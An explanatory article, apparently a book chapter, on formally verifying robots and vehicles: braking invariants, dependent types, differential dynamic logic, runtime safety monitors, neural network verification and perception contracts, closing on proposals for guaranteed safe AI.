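Suppose a car is driving at speed v straight towards a stationary obstacle, with a gap of d between them. At least once every T seconds, the computer reads v and d. It then either brakes or sets an acceleration between 0 and A, and that command stays in force until the next decision. The brakes slow the car at a rate of b or more, and the car never reverses. The specification is that d never falls below zero.

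The computer may accelerate only if the car could still stop after the worst that can follow, which is accelerating as hard as possible for the full T seconds and then having to brake:

1. While accelerating, the car travels vT + AT²/2.
2. Its speed is now v + AT.
3. Braking from a speed u takes u/b seconds at an average speed of u/2, so the car travels a further u²/(2b), where u = v + AT.

The gap therefore has to be at least

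need(v) = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

With v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the three terms are 1 metre, 0.01 metres and 10.40 metres, for a total of 11.41 metres.

To prove that this rule works, an engineer might try to show that if d ≥ 0 now, then d ≥ 0 a moment later. But that is false. A car one centimetre from the obstacle at 10 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0 and is about to crash. The water tank controller ran into the same problem. The engineer needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every decision and every stretch of motion preserves, and that implies the specification. For the car it is

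d ≥ v²/(2b),

which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof has three parts.

The invariant has to be assumed for the starting state, because no controller can keep a car from crashing if it starts at full speed a centimetre from a wall.

**While braking.** Let m = d − v²/(2b), the distance to spare. The gap d shrinks at the rate v. If the brakes actually slow the car at a rate β, then v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate vβ/b. So m changes at the rate

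vβ/b − v = v(β/b − 1),

which is never negative as long as β ≥ b. Braking never uses up any of the distance to spare.

**While accelerating.** After t seconds at an acceleration a, the gap is d − vt − at²/2 and the speed is v + at. The invariant then requires

d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b).

The right-hand side grows with both a and t, so it is at most need(v), its value when a = A and t = T. The computer accelerated only because d was at least need(v), so the invariant holds throughout.

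Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the invariant implies d ≥ 0, which completes the proof. It covers every speed, every gap and every positive A, b and T.

A dependent type can express the rule for the program. In Lean's notation, where ∨ means "or" and ℝ is the type of real numbers, the permitted commands at speed v and gap d are

```
def Command (v d : ℝ) :=
  { a : ℝ // a ≤ -b ∨ (0 ≤ a ∧ a ≤ A ∧ need v ≤ d) }
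```

A controller that obeys the rule has the type Π(v : ℝ). Π(d : ℝ). Command v d. Because the type depends on the speed and the gap, a programmer can prove that an acceleration of 2 m/s² is permitted at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 metres, but not with a gap of 11. As with the speed clamp, the manufacturer can replace the controller with any other of this type without redoing the proof about motion.

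### Weaker brakes

Now suppose wet leaves on the road reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², while the program still uses 5. At a gap of 11.41 metres the computer accelerates the car, as the rule permits. It brakes a tenth of a second later, but the car needs 14.02 metres in all to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s, or 16 km/h.

The proof is still correct, and a type checker would accept the controller. But the second part of the proof relies on β ≥ b. With β = 4 and b = 5, the factor β/b − 1 is −0.2, so the car loses 20 centimetres of its spare distance for every metre it travels while braking.

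The engineers could have chosen a smaller b. *Synchronous Programming and Refinement Types in Robotics* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, 2022) bases a model car's braking rate on guidance from American highway officials, which gives 3.4 m/s² for a full-sized car. With that figure, the car in the example would allow 16.31 metres for stopping. It would have stopped safely on the leaves, but on a dry road it would often brake earlier than necessary. Choosing b requires measurements of tyres, road surfaces and worn brake pads, which a proof assistant cannot supply.

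### Proofs about motion

The best-known tool for such proofs, KeYmaera X, does not rest on dependent types. It is a proof assistant for differential dynamic logic, a logic whose programs can contain differential equations alongside ordinary commands. If α is such a program, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. The theorem about the car looks like this:

d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(decide; move)*] d ≥ 0

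Here "decide" stands for the computer's choice of a, and "move" for the equations d′ = −v and v′ = a, which the car follows for at most T seconds. The star means any number of repetitions. A run may end at any point during "move", so the formula also covers the moments between decisions.

Once the user has supplied the invariant, the statements left to prove are mostly inequalities between real numbers, which are easier for a computer than statements about whole numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". The algorithm can take impractically long, but problems the size of the braking example are manageable.

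The drone project VeriDrone did this kind of work in Coq, which does have dependent types. In *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems*, Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues defined hybrid systems from first principles, using Coq's existing library of real analysis. They then proved the rule behind the braking step. André Platzer, who developed differential dynamic logic, calls this rule differential induction. In its simplest form, the rule is that a quantity that starts at zero or more, and never has a negative rate of change, stays at zero or more. Mathematicians had already proved it on paper, but the team discovered only while completing the proof in Coq that several of their early adaptations were unsound for subtle reasons. A tool that had adopted one of those versions as a basic rule could have certified unsafe drones.

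VeriDrone's simplest product is a speed monitor that sits between a quadcopter's ordinary control software and its motors. Let p be the acceleration that the software proposes, and Δ the longest time before the monitor runs again. The monitor passes p on if

v + pΔ ≤ the speed limit,

and otherwise commands an acceleration of zero. With a limit of 20 m/s, Δ = 0.1 s and a current speed of 19.5 m/s, it would allow an acceleration of 4, which leads to 19.9 m/s at most, but not 6, which could lead to 20.1. The theorem makes no assumption about the control software. It also goes further than the type of the speed clamp, which limited only the number in a command, because it limits the drone's speed as the equations of motion describe it. These equations leave out the wind. Malecha and colleagues had begun to prove a different kind of theorem for that, in which any violation of a boundary must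 be due to a disturbance such as a gust.

They also combined simple monitors into one that keeps a quadcopter inside a cube, and proved that the same can be done for any shape made of such blocks. For instance, a drone could fly over and around its pilot without ever coming within 10 feet. The proof for the cube involves the trigonometry of a tilting aircraft, which is hard for automatic solvers. The paper does not report any flights.

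Malecha and colleagues write that the use of type theory "is not essential" to any of this. They needed a logic rich enough to hold the physics, the C code and the compiler in one place, so that a theorem about one could serve as a premise for the next. KeYmaera X is better suited to the physics but was not built for reasoning about C. Engineers who use separate tools have to carry a formula from one to the other, and somebody must then check that it means the same thing in both. (VeriDrone isn't free of outside tools either. For some arithmetic it can call a solver whose answers Coq does not check.)

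### Real numbers and rounding

The proof about the car uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Most processors calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. A rounding error could make a gap that is slightly too small look sufficient.

Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, dealt with this for a monitor that uses nearly the same rule as the car. Somebody had already proved their formula sound in KeYmaera X. It also allows for an obstacle that moves at up to V metres a second, which adds

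V · (T + (v + AT)/b),

the distance the obstacle can cover before the car stops. If a pedestrian is walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s, the car needs 2.14 seconds to stop in the worst case, so the gap must be 3.21 metres longer. When V is zero, the formula reduces to need(v).

HELIX translates the formula into efficient low-level code through a series of intermediate languages, with proofs in Coq. The formula operates on lists of coordinates and constants, and dependent types like `Vec` help modestly by preventing anyone from connecting two operations whose lists have different lengths. An older, unverified program called SPIRAL generates steps for rearranging the calculation so that it runs faster. Each step has to match a lemma that Coq has checked, so a bad step causes an error message instead of a bad program.

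Rounding makes it impossible to prove that the final code always gives exactly the same answer as the formula. Zaliva and colleagues therefore proved that whenever the exact formula gives "unsafe", so does the code. This weaker guarantee is still enough for safety, though the code may sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily. To calculate the safety margin needed, they set a range for each input, such as speeds up to 20 m/s and positions within 5 kilometres of the origin, and worked out the largest possible rounding errors on the two sides of the comparison. These errors add up to about a trillionth of a metre, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom, so the code requires a gap that much longer than the formula does.

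ROSCoq, which Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper presented in 2015, avoids rounding. Its programs represent a real number as a procedure that can calculate any requested number of digits. No program can always decide whether two such numbers are equal, because it might go on comparing digits forever, so comparisons still need a small tolerance. ROSCoq describes a robot as a set of components, including its sensors and motors, that exchange messages. Chen and colleagues note that it uses dependent pairs to relate several of the robot's variables. Anand and Knepper wrote a program in Coq that drives a small wheeled robot to a requested position, proved properties of the whole system, and ran the program on the robot.

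### Late decisions and wrong readings

Rounding is one of the car's smallest problems. The table shows the formula's results for the same car at 10 m/s, with one thing changed at a time.

| Change | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.41 m |
| Floating-point rounding | 11.41 m, plus about a trillionth of a metre |
| Distance reading 5 cm too long | 11.46 m |
| True speed 10.5 m/s when the sensor reads 10 | 12.51 m |
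| One decision skipped, so that T is 0.2 s | 12.86 m |
| Distance reading 0.2 s old at a steady 10 m/s | 13.41 m |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 14.02 m |

An error of half a metre per second in the speed uses up over a metre of the gap, mostly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Errors can also occur together. Once somebody has measured how large each error can be, an engineer can prove the theorem again with a longer gap.

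Timing is hard to verify because a program's source code doesn't determine how long it takes to run. VeriDrone's model includes a countdown timer that starts at Δ or less whenever the monitor runs, and the drone can move only while the timer is at zero or above. The theorem therefore assumes that the monitor runs at least once every Δ units of time. Malecha and colleagues suggest compiling monitors directly into hardware, where it is easier to prove how long a calculation takes. They left sensor error for future work.

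MARVeLus, the language with refinement types that Chen and colleagues used for the water tank, has had more trials on real machines. In the 2022 experiment, a small wheeled robot drove at 0.8 m/s towards an obstacle 5 metres away. Its braking program, which a solver had checked, had an invariant much like the car's and kept an extra half-metre in reserve. The robot stopped without hitting anything, but about 20 centimetres from where the simulation had predicted. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the lidar, which took about five readings a second while the program made ten decisions. The reserve was useful because the robot travels 16 centimetres between readings at that speed.

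In a harder experiment from 2024, Chen and colleagues had one robot follow another along an 8-metre track. The follower knew only the leader's position and speed, and had to avoid a collision whatever the leader did within its acceleration limits. They ran ten trials with the leader braking to a halt, ten with it slowing to a crawl and ten with it parked. The robots never collided, and the smallest final gap was 28 centimetres. Thirty runs without a collision support only the claim that the robots would collide in at most about one run in ten, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof.

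The program has 52 lines of executable code and 37 lines of types, and an ordinary laptop checked it in less than 1.3 seconds. The check is fast partly because the method simplifies the physics. Time in MARVeLus advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and the car's speed stays constant within each step, so a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s covers 1.00 metres in the first step instead of 1.01. The researchers add extra distance to the braking rule to compensate, but the solver checks only the stepwise motion, so it doesn't confirm that the extra distance is enough for a real car.

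A MARVeLus programmer has to state the link to the real world explicitly by writing, in effect, "this formula `models` that sensor". The solver uses the formula and the robot uses the sensor, but the language doesn't check that they agree. For the 2024 trials, the researchers say they trusted the compiler, the supporting software, the simulated car dynamics, the sensors, the motors, and a radio link that delivered the leader's position instantly and without error. On a public road, the follower would have to measure that position itself.

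### Plans as proofs

A robot also has to carry out tasks in a sensible order, and types can help by keeping track of physical resources. In ordinary logic, if a robot is holding a block, and holding a block lets it put the block on the table, we can conclude that the block is on the table and the robot is still holding it. Linear logic prevents this by requiring the proof to use each assumption exactly once, so putting the block down uses up the fact that the robot was holding it.

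Cowley and Taylor, in *My Types Depend on My Robots My Robots Depend on My Types*, built linear logic into Coq for a mobile robot that stacks blocks. Their example has four commands:

1. Fetch a block.
2. Put it on the table.
3. Fetch another block.
4. Stack it on the first.

The theorem is that an empty table and an empty gripper can become a table with one block on top of another. Each command is a step in the proof, and Coq's tactics automatically check that the gripper is free when it needs to be and that the blocks do not collide. If the programmer left out the second command, the robot would try to fetch a block with a full gripper, and Coq would reject the plan. The programmer writes what looks like an ordinary script and never has to write a proof by hand.

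An AI planner can write the plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Its input language has to be restricted to keep the search fast, so it can't express recursion or some of the more general properties a user may care about. *Actions you can handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) translates finished plans into Agda, where users can state and prove such properties. The search can then stay outside the trusted base, as with tactics. The paper proposes this method for plans in general, not for one particular robot.

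The most ambitious of these designs tries to put plans and physical motion into the same type system. Gustafson, Culbertson and Koditschek (2021), in *Hybrid dynamical type theories for navigation*, define types such as At(x), for a robot that has reached the point x, See(n), for one that can see n obstacles, and Safe(c), for a proof that the controller c keeps its distance from all of them. Their main example is a robot that has to reach a goal without coming within a distance R of any obstacle. The type of its controller means roughly this:

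given a safe starting position, the controller either reaches the goal or returns two obstacles that are less than 2R apart, and it comes with a proof that it is safe.

The exception is needed because the robot could not pass between two such obstacles with a clearance of R on each side. An engineer could connect this controller to another whose type starts where this one's ends, and the type checker would confirm that they fit together.

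This is a design for a language more than a verified robot. The controller is written in pseudocode, and the safety proof is a placeholder that refers to an earlier geometric argument. Gustafson and colleagues also describe their translation from temporal logic, the usual language for robot specifications, as conjectural. Another researcher had already implemented the navigation algorithm, but that implementation does not test the type theory.

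All these proofs about plans depend on each action having the effect described in the system model. If the gripper drops the block, the rest of the plan is still a valid proof about the model, but the model no longer matches the real table.

### A separate safety component

Verifying a robot's whole control program is often impractical, so many engineers leave it unverified and add a small component that can overrule it. VeriDrone's monitors do this. So does VeriPhy, which starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic and uses verified compilation to generate machine code for a fallback controller and for monitors that check the robot's behaviour as it runs. According to Chen and colleagues, VeriPhy's developers tried it on a wheeled robot. Such monitors can also detect when conditions differ from the system model. On wet leaves, for example, a monitor could compare the car's actual deceleration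 with the assumed 5 m/s². That would help if the car had braked gently a minute earlier. But if the emergency stop is the first time the computer uses the brakes on that road, the monitor detects the problem when the car has 10.4 metres left and needs 13 to stop.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents such an architecture for robots that inspect nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used collection of software that connects a robot's components. Unverified ROS software handles the driving, while an independent safety component monitors the lidar and requests a stop if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. An intermediary program passes on the driving commands unless the safety component has requested a stop, when it sends a speed of zero instead.

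The team did not use dependent types. They wrote the safety component as an agent, a program that holds explicit beliefs and acts on them by fixed rules, and explored all its behaviours with a model checker. They used Dafny to prove that the intermediary always turns a requested stop into a speed of zero and passes other commands through unchanged. That proof covers a Dafny version of the intermediary, but the robot runs a Python version.

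The requirement in English is that the robot "must stop immediately". The model checker could not express explicit times, so the verified property is only that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. A robot that took an hour to stop would satisfy this property. The property would also hold if the wheels kept turning, because the agent's single rule is to send the stop command and then record that it has stopped.

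The braking formula shows how much the timing matters. If the robot braked at 5 m/s² and took a tenth of a second to react, it could stop within 5 centimetres only from 0.37 m/s or less, a slow walking pace. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing times and suggest a way to add them.

They tested the design in a simulated waste store and then on a four-wheeled robot in a laboratory. The robot stopped every time they moved cones or barrels into its path. In the simulation, the safety component had to step in so often that the team adjusted the route planner to keep the robot out of tight spaces. This is decent evidence that the component was needed. However, the two halves of the system shared a computer and a lidar, so a faulty lidar could give both halves wrong readings, much as faulty altitude readings brought down the MK30s. Benjumea and colleagues plan to separate the halves.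 They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, since a robot might halt next to a hazard.

### Use outside the laboratory

As far as the published work shows, nobody has used dependent types to verify how a controller moves a drone or vehicle in regular service. These trials used small wheeled robots in controlled surroundings, with researchers standing by.

Industry has adopted related but less demanding methods. Engineers have used SCADE, a commercial tool descended from the same family of languages as MARVeLus, to produce avionics for airliners. Languages in this family guarantee that a program uses a fixed amount of memory and has no circular dependencies, which a compiler can check without dependent types. The HACMS helicopter also flew with verified software, but the theorem concerned the separation of its programs, not its flight path. *Formal verification of safety-critical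 aerospace systems* (Paul, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues, 2023) offers verified algorithms, proof libraries and in-flight checks for autonomous aircraft, as a step towards an "Internet of Planes".

Part of the reason is that a proof like VeriDrone's requires someone who knows both flight dynamics and Coq, and few people do. AI systems that write proofs should make this much less of an obstacle. Another reason is that there are good alternatives. KeYmaera X handles the physics with less effort, and an automatic solver can check a braking program in about a second. Dependent types have a clearer advantage when one theorem has to connect a machine's motion to the code that runs on it, but most manufacturers have not yet asked for one.

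The whole braking argument depends on d being the real distance to the obstacle, and reducing the work needed for proofs will not establish that it is. In many vehicles, a neural network estimates d from camera images.

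## What can be proved when part of the system is a neural network?

A neural network that estimates a distance from a camera image is a very long formula. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this through several layers to produce the distance. The weights are set by a training program, not chosen by an engineer. The program compares the network's estimates with the correct distances for many example images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error.

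The proofs so far depended on somebody having written the rules. The programmer of the speed clamp knew why each branch was safe, and her proof recorded her reasons. A trained network doesn't come with such reasons. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) call it "sub-symbolic" because its knowledge consists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Nobody can therefore divide it into meaningful parts and reason about them one by one.

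The specification is also missing. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must stop at least ten feet away if it sees a pedestrian. An engineer can write "stop" and "ten feet" as formulas about speeds and positions. She would also need a formula for "sees a pedestrian" that is true of exactly the pixel grids that show a pedestrian, in any coat, at any angle and in any weather. She uses a neural network because she can't write that formula.

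### Bounds for a region of inputs

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function, and engineers can prove that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a certain region.

A network with a single rectified unit is small enough to check by hand. A rectified unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. Suppose the network receives the gap d to an obstacle, between 0 and 100 metres, and outputs a speed in metres per second:

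speed = 0.5d − 0.5 · relu(d − 40)

The specification is that the speed is between 0 and 20 for every d in that range.

The crudest method is to bound each term separately. The first term is between 0 and 50. The unit's output is between 0 and 60, so half of it is between 0 and 30. The speed is therefore between −30 and 50. This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification, because the method doesn't use the fact that both terms depend on the same d.

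Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer:

- If d ≤ 40, the unit outputs 0, and the speed is 0.5d, which is between 0 and 20.
- If d > 40, the unit outputs d − 40, and the speed is 0.5d − 0.5(d − 40) = 20.

This proves the specification, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

A faster method bounds the unit between two straight lines instead of splitting it into cases. For d between 0 and 100, relu(d − 40) is at least d − 40 and at most 0.6d, the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. The speed is therefore at least 0.5d − 0.3d = 0.2d, which is never negative, and at most 0.5d − 0.5(d − 40) = 20. In a deep network the lines lose some precision at every layer, so the best solvers start with lines and split only the units that make the bounds too loose.

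Training seldom produces such convenient weights. If the second weight had been 0.49, the speed for gaps above 40 metres would be 0.01d + 19.6, which reaches 20.6 at 100 metres. A solver would report such a gap as a counterexample.

### From ACAS Xu to photographs

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks of 300 rectified units each, with five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write down which advice would be wrong in which situations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such properties along with a solver called Reluplex, which took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen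 and colleagues (2026) now give solvers just under two minutes for each of the 186 combinations of network and property.

The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million weights, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The solver tries to prove that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same no matter which pixels become slightly lighter or darker.

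These proofs are harder to obtain than correct answers. One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% of them right. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the photographs that the answer stays right when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range (less than 1%). In another set of problems, meant for indoor robots, the camera can move instead, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

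Proving that a network is robust does not prove that it recognises pedestrians. A network that classifies a photograph of a pedestrian as a lamp post is still robust if it gives the same answer after every small change to the photograph. The theorem also covers only existing photographs and small changes to them, so it does not cover new street scenes that differ by more than that.

A second network can supply the missing definition. In a benchmark from Stony Brook University, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into an image of a car at that distance. The solver must prove that another network's estimate stays close to the intended distance throughout a range of these numbers. This is much nearer to what a braking system needs. But "an image of a car 20 metres away" now means whatever the generator produces for that distance, and no theorem connects those images to real cars.

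### A solver's result as a lemma

A bound on a network's output matters only if it implies something about the machine the network controls. Daggitt and colleagues consider a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, and at every time step a network adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The specification is that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

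Existing tools could not quite prove this. A network solver has no description of the wind. Other tools, such as CORA, calculate every state that the network and the car can reach together, but their guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred time steps. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had obtained guarantees without a time limit by proving one property of the network with a solver and the rest in KeYmaera X. But they joined the two proofs with pen and paper, so no computer checked that both used the same property.

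Vehicle, a small language for specifying networks, is meant to close that gap. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the description of the physical world. To prove the specification Φ of the whole system, the engineer finds a property ψ of the network alone and proves two things:

- ψ(N), and
- for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

The work proceeds in five steps:

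1. The engineer writes ψ once, in Vehicle's language, together with the network's type.
2. Vehicle translates ψ into a penalty that training software can reduce, so that training pushes the network towards satisfying ψ.
3. Vehicle translates ψ into queries for a solver called Marabou, which searches for an input that violates it.
4. If no such input exists, Vehicle exports ψ to a proof assistant as a statement about a function whose contents are hidden.
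5. The engineer uses ψ as a lemma in proving Φ.

In the crosswind example, the network receives the newest sensor reading s′ and the previous one s, and outputs a change of velocity c. The property ψ is that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

In other words, c is within 1.25 of s − 2s′. The system model assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

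The proof about the car is short enough to give here. Let p, p′ and p″ be its positions at three successive steps. In each step the car moves by its own sideways velocity plus the wind. Between one step and the next, the network changes the velocity by c and the wind changes by some amount g, so

p″ − p′ = (p′ − p) + c + g.

Write the readings as s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′, where e and e′ are the sensor errors, and write c = s − 2s′ + r, where ψ guarantees that r is between −1.25 and 1.25. Substituting gives

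p″ = 2p′ − p + (p + e) − 2(p′ + e′) + r + g = e − 2e′ + r + g.

The old positions cancel, so errors never build up. The four remaining terms have sizes of at most 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 1, which add up to 3. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the centre line and its readings stay within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line of a road that extends 3 units to each side, it never leaves the road. ψ is the only fact about the network that the argument uses, so the manufacturer can retrain the network and rerun only the solver.

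An earlier version of Vehicle could export only to Agda. Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra (a commercial system that banks use), and proved the crosswind theorem in all four. Each addition took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle, compared with about 64,000 for its links to training software and solvers. Agda and Rocq have dependent types, so the network's type can include the number of inputs and outputs, as with `Vec`. Isabelle and Imandra lack dependent types, and in Isabelle, adding two arrays of different shapes yields an undefined value instead of a type error, so Vehicle checks the shapes before exporting.

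The network's weights never enter the proof assistant. Earlier attempts to put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra handled large networks poorly and supported only three kinds of operation, while the training software PyTorch has about 3,500.

### Dosing an antibiotic

The crosswind proof treats time as a series of steps, while Daggitt and colleagues' other case study, in Rocq, includes a physical process that changes continuously. A medical device gives a patient doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and a network chooses each dose from the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and current drug concentration. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds a safe maximum, however many doses the patient receives.

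After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak as the body absorbs the drug, then declines. The property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose would produce on its own is at most the safe maximum. If the maximum were 40 units and the patient's blood already contained 25, the new dose could add at most 15 at its peak.

The theorem also requires the device to wait until each dose has peaked before giving the next one. The drug already in the blood is then declining while the new dose takes effect, so the total never exceeds the sum in ψ. By induction, this holds after any number of doses.

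The calculation uses the time of the peak, ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This time is often irrational, so the solver cannot handle it exactly. Vehicle therefore uses upper and lower bounds on the quantities that depend on it, and a proof in Rocq shows that the bounds are valid. The full Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and depends on a mature library for derivatives and limits, whereas Agda's standard library has no agreed representation of the real numbers. Daggitt and colleagues believe that theirs is the first proof of this kind in a general-purpose proof assistant.

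This work is still far from ready for hospital use. The team trained a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to show that some network can satisfy the specification. The solver checked patients aged 18 to 89 with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, so the theorem doesn't apply to a 90-year-old. The equations treat the whole body as a single container of blood. A network that never gave vancomycin would satisfy ψ, even though the infection might kill the patient.

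### Trusting the solver

The proof assistant accepts ψ(N) without checking it. In Agda, Rocq and Imandra, ψ enters the proof as an axiom, which readers can find by listing the axioms. In Isabelle, it is an explicit assumption of the theorem. Agda and Rocq can also call Vehicle to compare the network file with a digital fingerprint of the one that the solver checked, so a colleague cannot swap in another network unnoticed. But anyone relying on the proof must also trust the solver and Vehicle's translations. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mistranslation unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

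Solvers do make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the thirteen solvers, counting cases where a solver reported a violation without supplying the counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug, had 955. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months.)

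Rounding causes a subtler problem, as it did for the braking formula, because many solvers reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues explain that for inputs very close to the limit, whether a counterexample counts as valid can depend on numerical details of how the network is run. A small safety margin, like the one in HELIX, can guard against this.

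The best remedy would be for solvers to output proofs that a small checker can confirm, as tactics do. Several groups have built such solvers, Imandra has a verified checker for these proofs, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require them. Vehicle does not yet use these proofs.

### Three assumptions about the world

Even a perfect solver would leave the theorem dependent on its description of the world. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that proofs about physical machines usually make:

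1. The machine already has the relevant facts about its surroundings in symbolic form, such as the positions of all obstacles, at least to within a known error.
2. The designer has a complete description of what every agent might do, including other drivers.
3. The designer knows equations of motion that accurately predict the effect of each action.

The braking rule depends on a correct gap, an obstacle that moves no faster than expected, and brakes that work as assumed. The crosswind car example has no other road users, but it requires a sensor error of at most 0.25 and a wind that changes gradually.

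Even if an engineer can't prove anything useful about a network, they can still place a verified monitor like VeriDrone's between it and the motors, including while the network is learning by trial and error. Fulton and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Road Runner with a system called FOSSIL. FOSSIL locates the car and the coyote by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures, and it blocks any move that would break the safety rule. The network still learns from the whole screen, so it can pursue the bird seed that earns points, even though the safety rule doesn't cover bird seed.

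They also tried to teach the network to avoid unsafe states by penalising every unsafe move it attempted. The penalties lowered its score and did not steer it away from those states.

A monitor makes the second half of the system trustworthy but doesn't improve the first half, the picture matching. If the matching misses the coyote, the monitor will permit a collision, and Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL doesn't ensure reliable matching. Somebody also has to design and verify, in advance, a response for when the monitor detects a broken assumption. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect weak brakes but can't by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions.

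### Perception contracts

The first of the three assumptions allows for a known error, so engineers have tried to find out how large a vision system's error is. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the idea to driving with a faulty speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles an hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

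A perception contract makes this precise. For each true state x of the machine, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the vision system might produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance.** Whenever the true state is x, the vision system's estimate is in M(x), under all the permitted conditions.
- **Correctness.** The machine stays safe whichever estimates from M(x) it receives.

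Engineers can prove correctness, which concerns physics and control. Conformance depends on networks, cameras and light, and Li and colleagues measured it by sampling because they consider their vision systems far too complex for network solvers.

Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. They varied the brightness of the daylight and the angle of the sun, and an algorithm discarded the conditions for which it could not prove a safe landing. These included dim light, as one would expect, but also a range of nearly normal brightness in which glare hid the runway. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 out of 10 in the discarded conditions were unsafe.

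The contract held for 92.4% of 40,000 samples. A standard inequality converts this into a statement about the true rate. If a fraction q of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true fraction is at least

q − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For δ = 0.001 this gives 0.924 − 0.009, or about 91.5%, although the inequality strictly needs fresh samples and the team had also used these to construct the contract. As a separate check, the 30 landings produced 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% conformed, so on average about 14 per landing did not. The theorem requires every estimate in a landing to conform, so it did not strictly cover at least some of these landings. The evidence that those were safe is that the simulated aircraft landed.

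Engineers can also use the measured error while the machine is running. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a set of possible true positions for each estimate. A real quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad when the ordinary controller failed to. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied a similar method to cruise control. If the camera indicates a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 24 to 33, the car behaves as if it were 24. They tested the method in 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. It prevented the violation in 33 of them, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to learned sets that did not contain the true value.

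Newer methods have the same dependence. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a controller that was safe in every run of a test with small racing cars, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method. Its "hard guarantees on safety" hold only if the bound on the perception error is valid.

That bound comes from samples, and samples from sunny days are poor evidence of how the system will perform in fog. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, note that nobody had shown how well such guarantees hold once visual conditions change. They propose a guarantee that weakens instead of failing. Engineers collect data in the new surroundings and calculate the probability that the original system model still applies there. If that probability is 90%, and the machine is safe with probability at least 99% whenever the model applies,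 the overall probability of safety is at least about 89%. That is far too low for a car, but it is better than a 99% figure that no longer holds. The team has tested the method on two small simulated problems.

### AI with quantitative guarantees

Some researchers want to extend this approach from vehicles to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that an AI system should come with three things:

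- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

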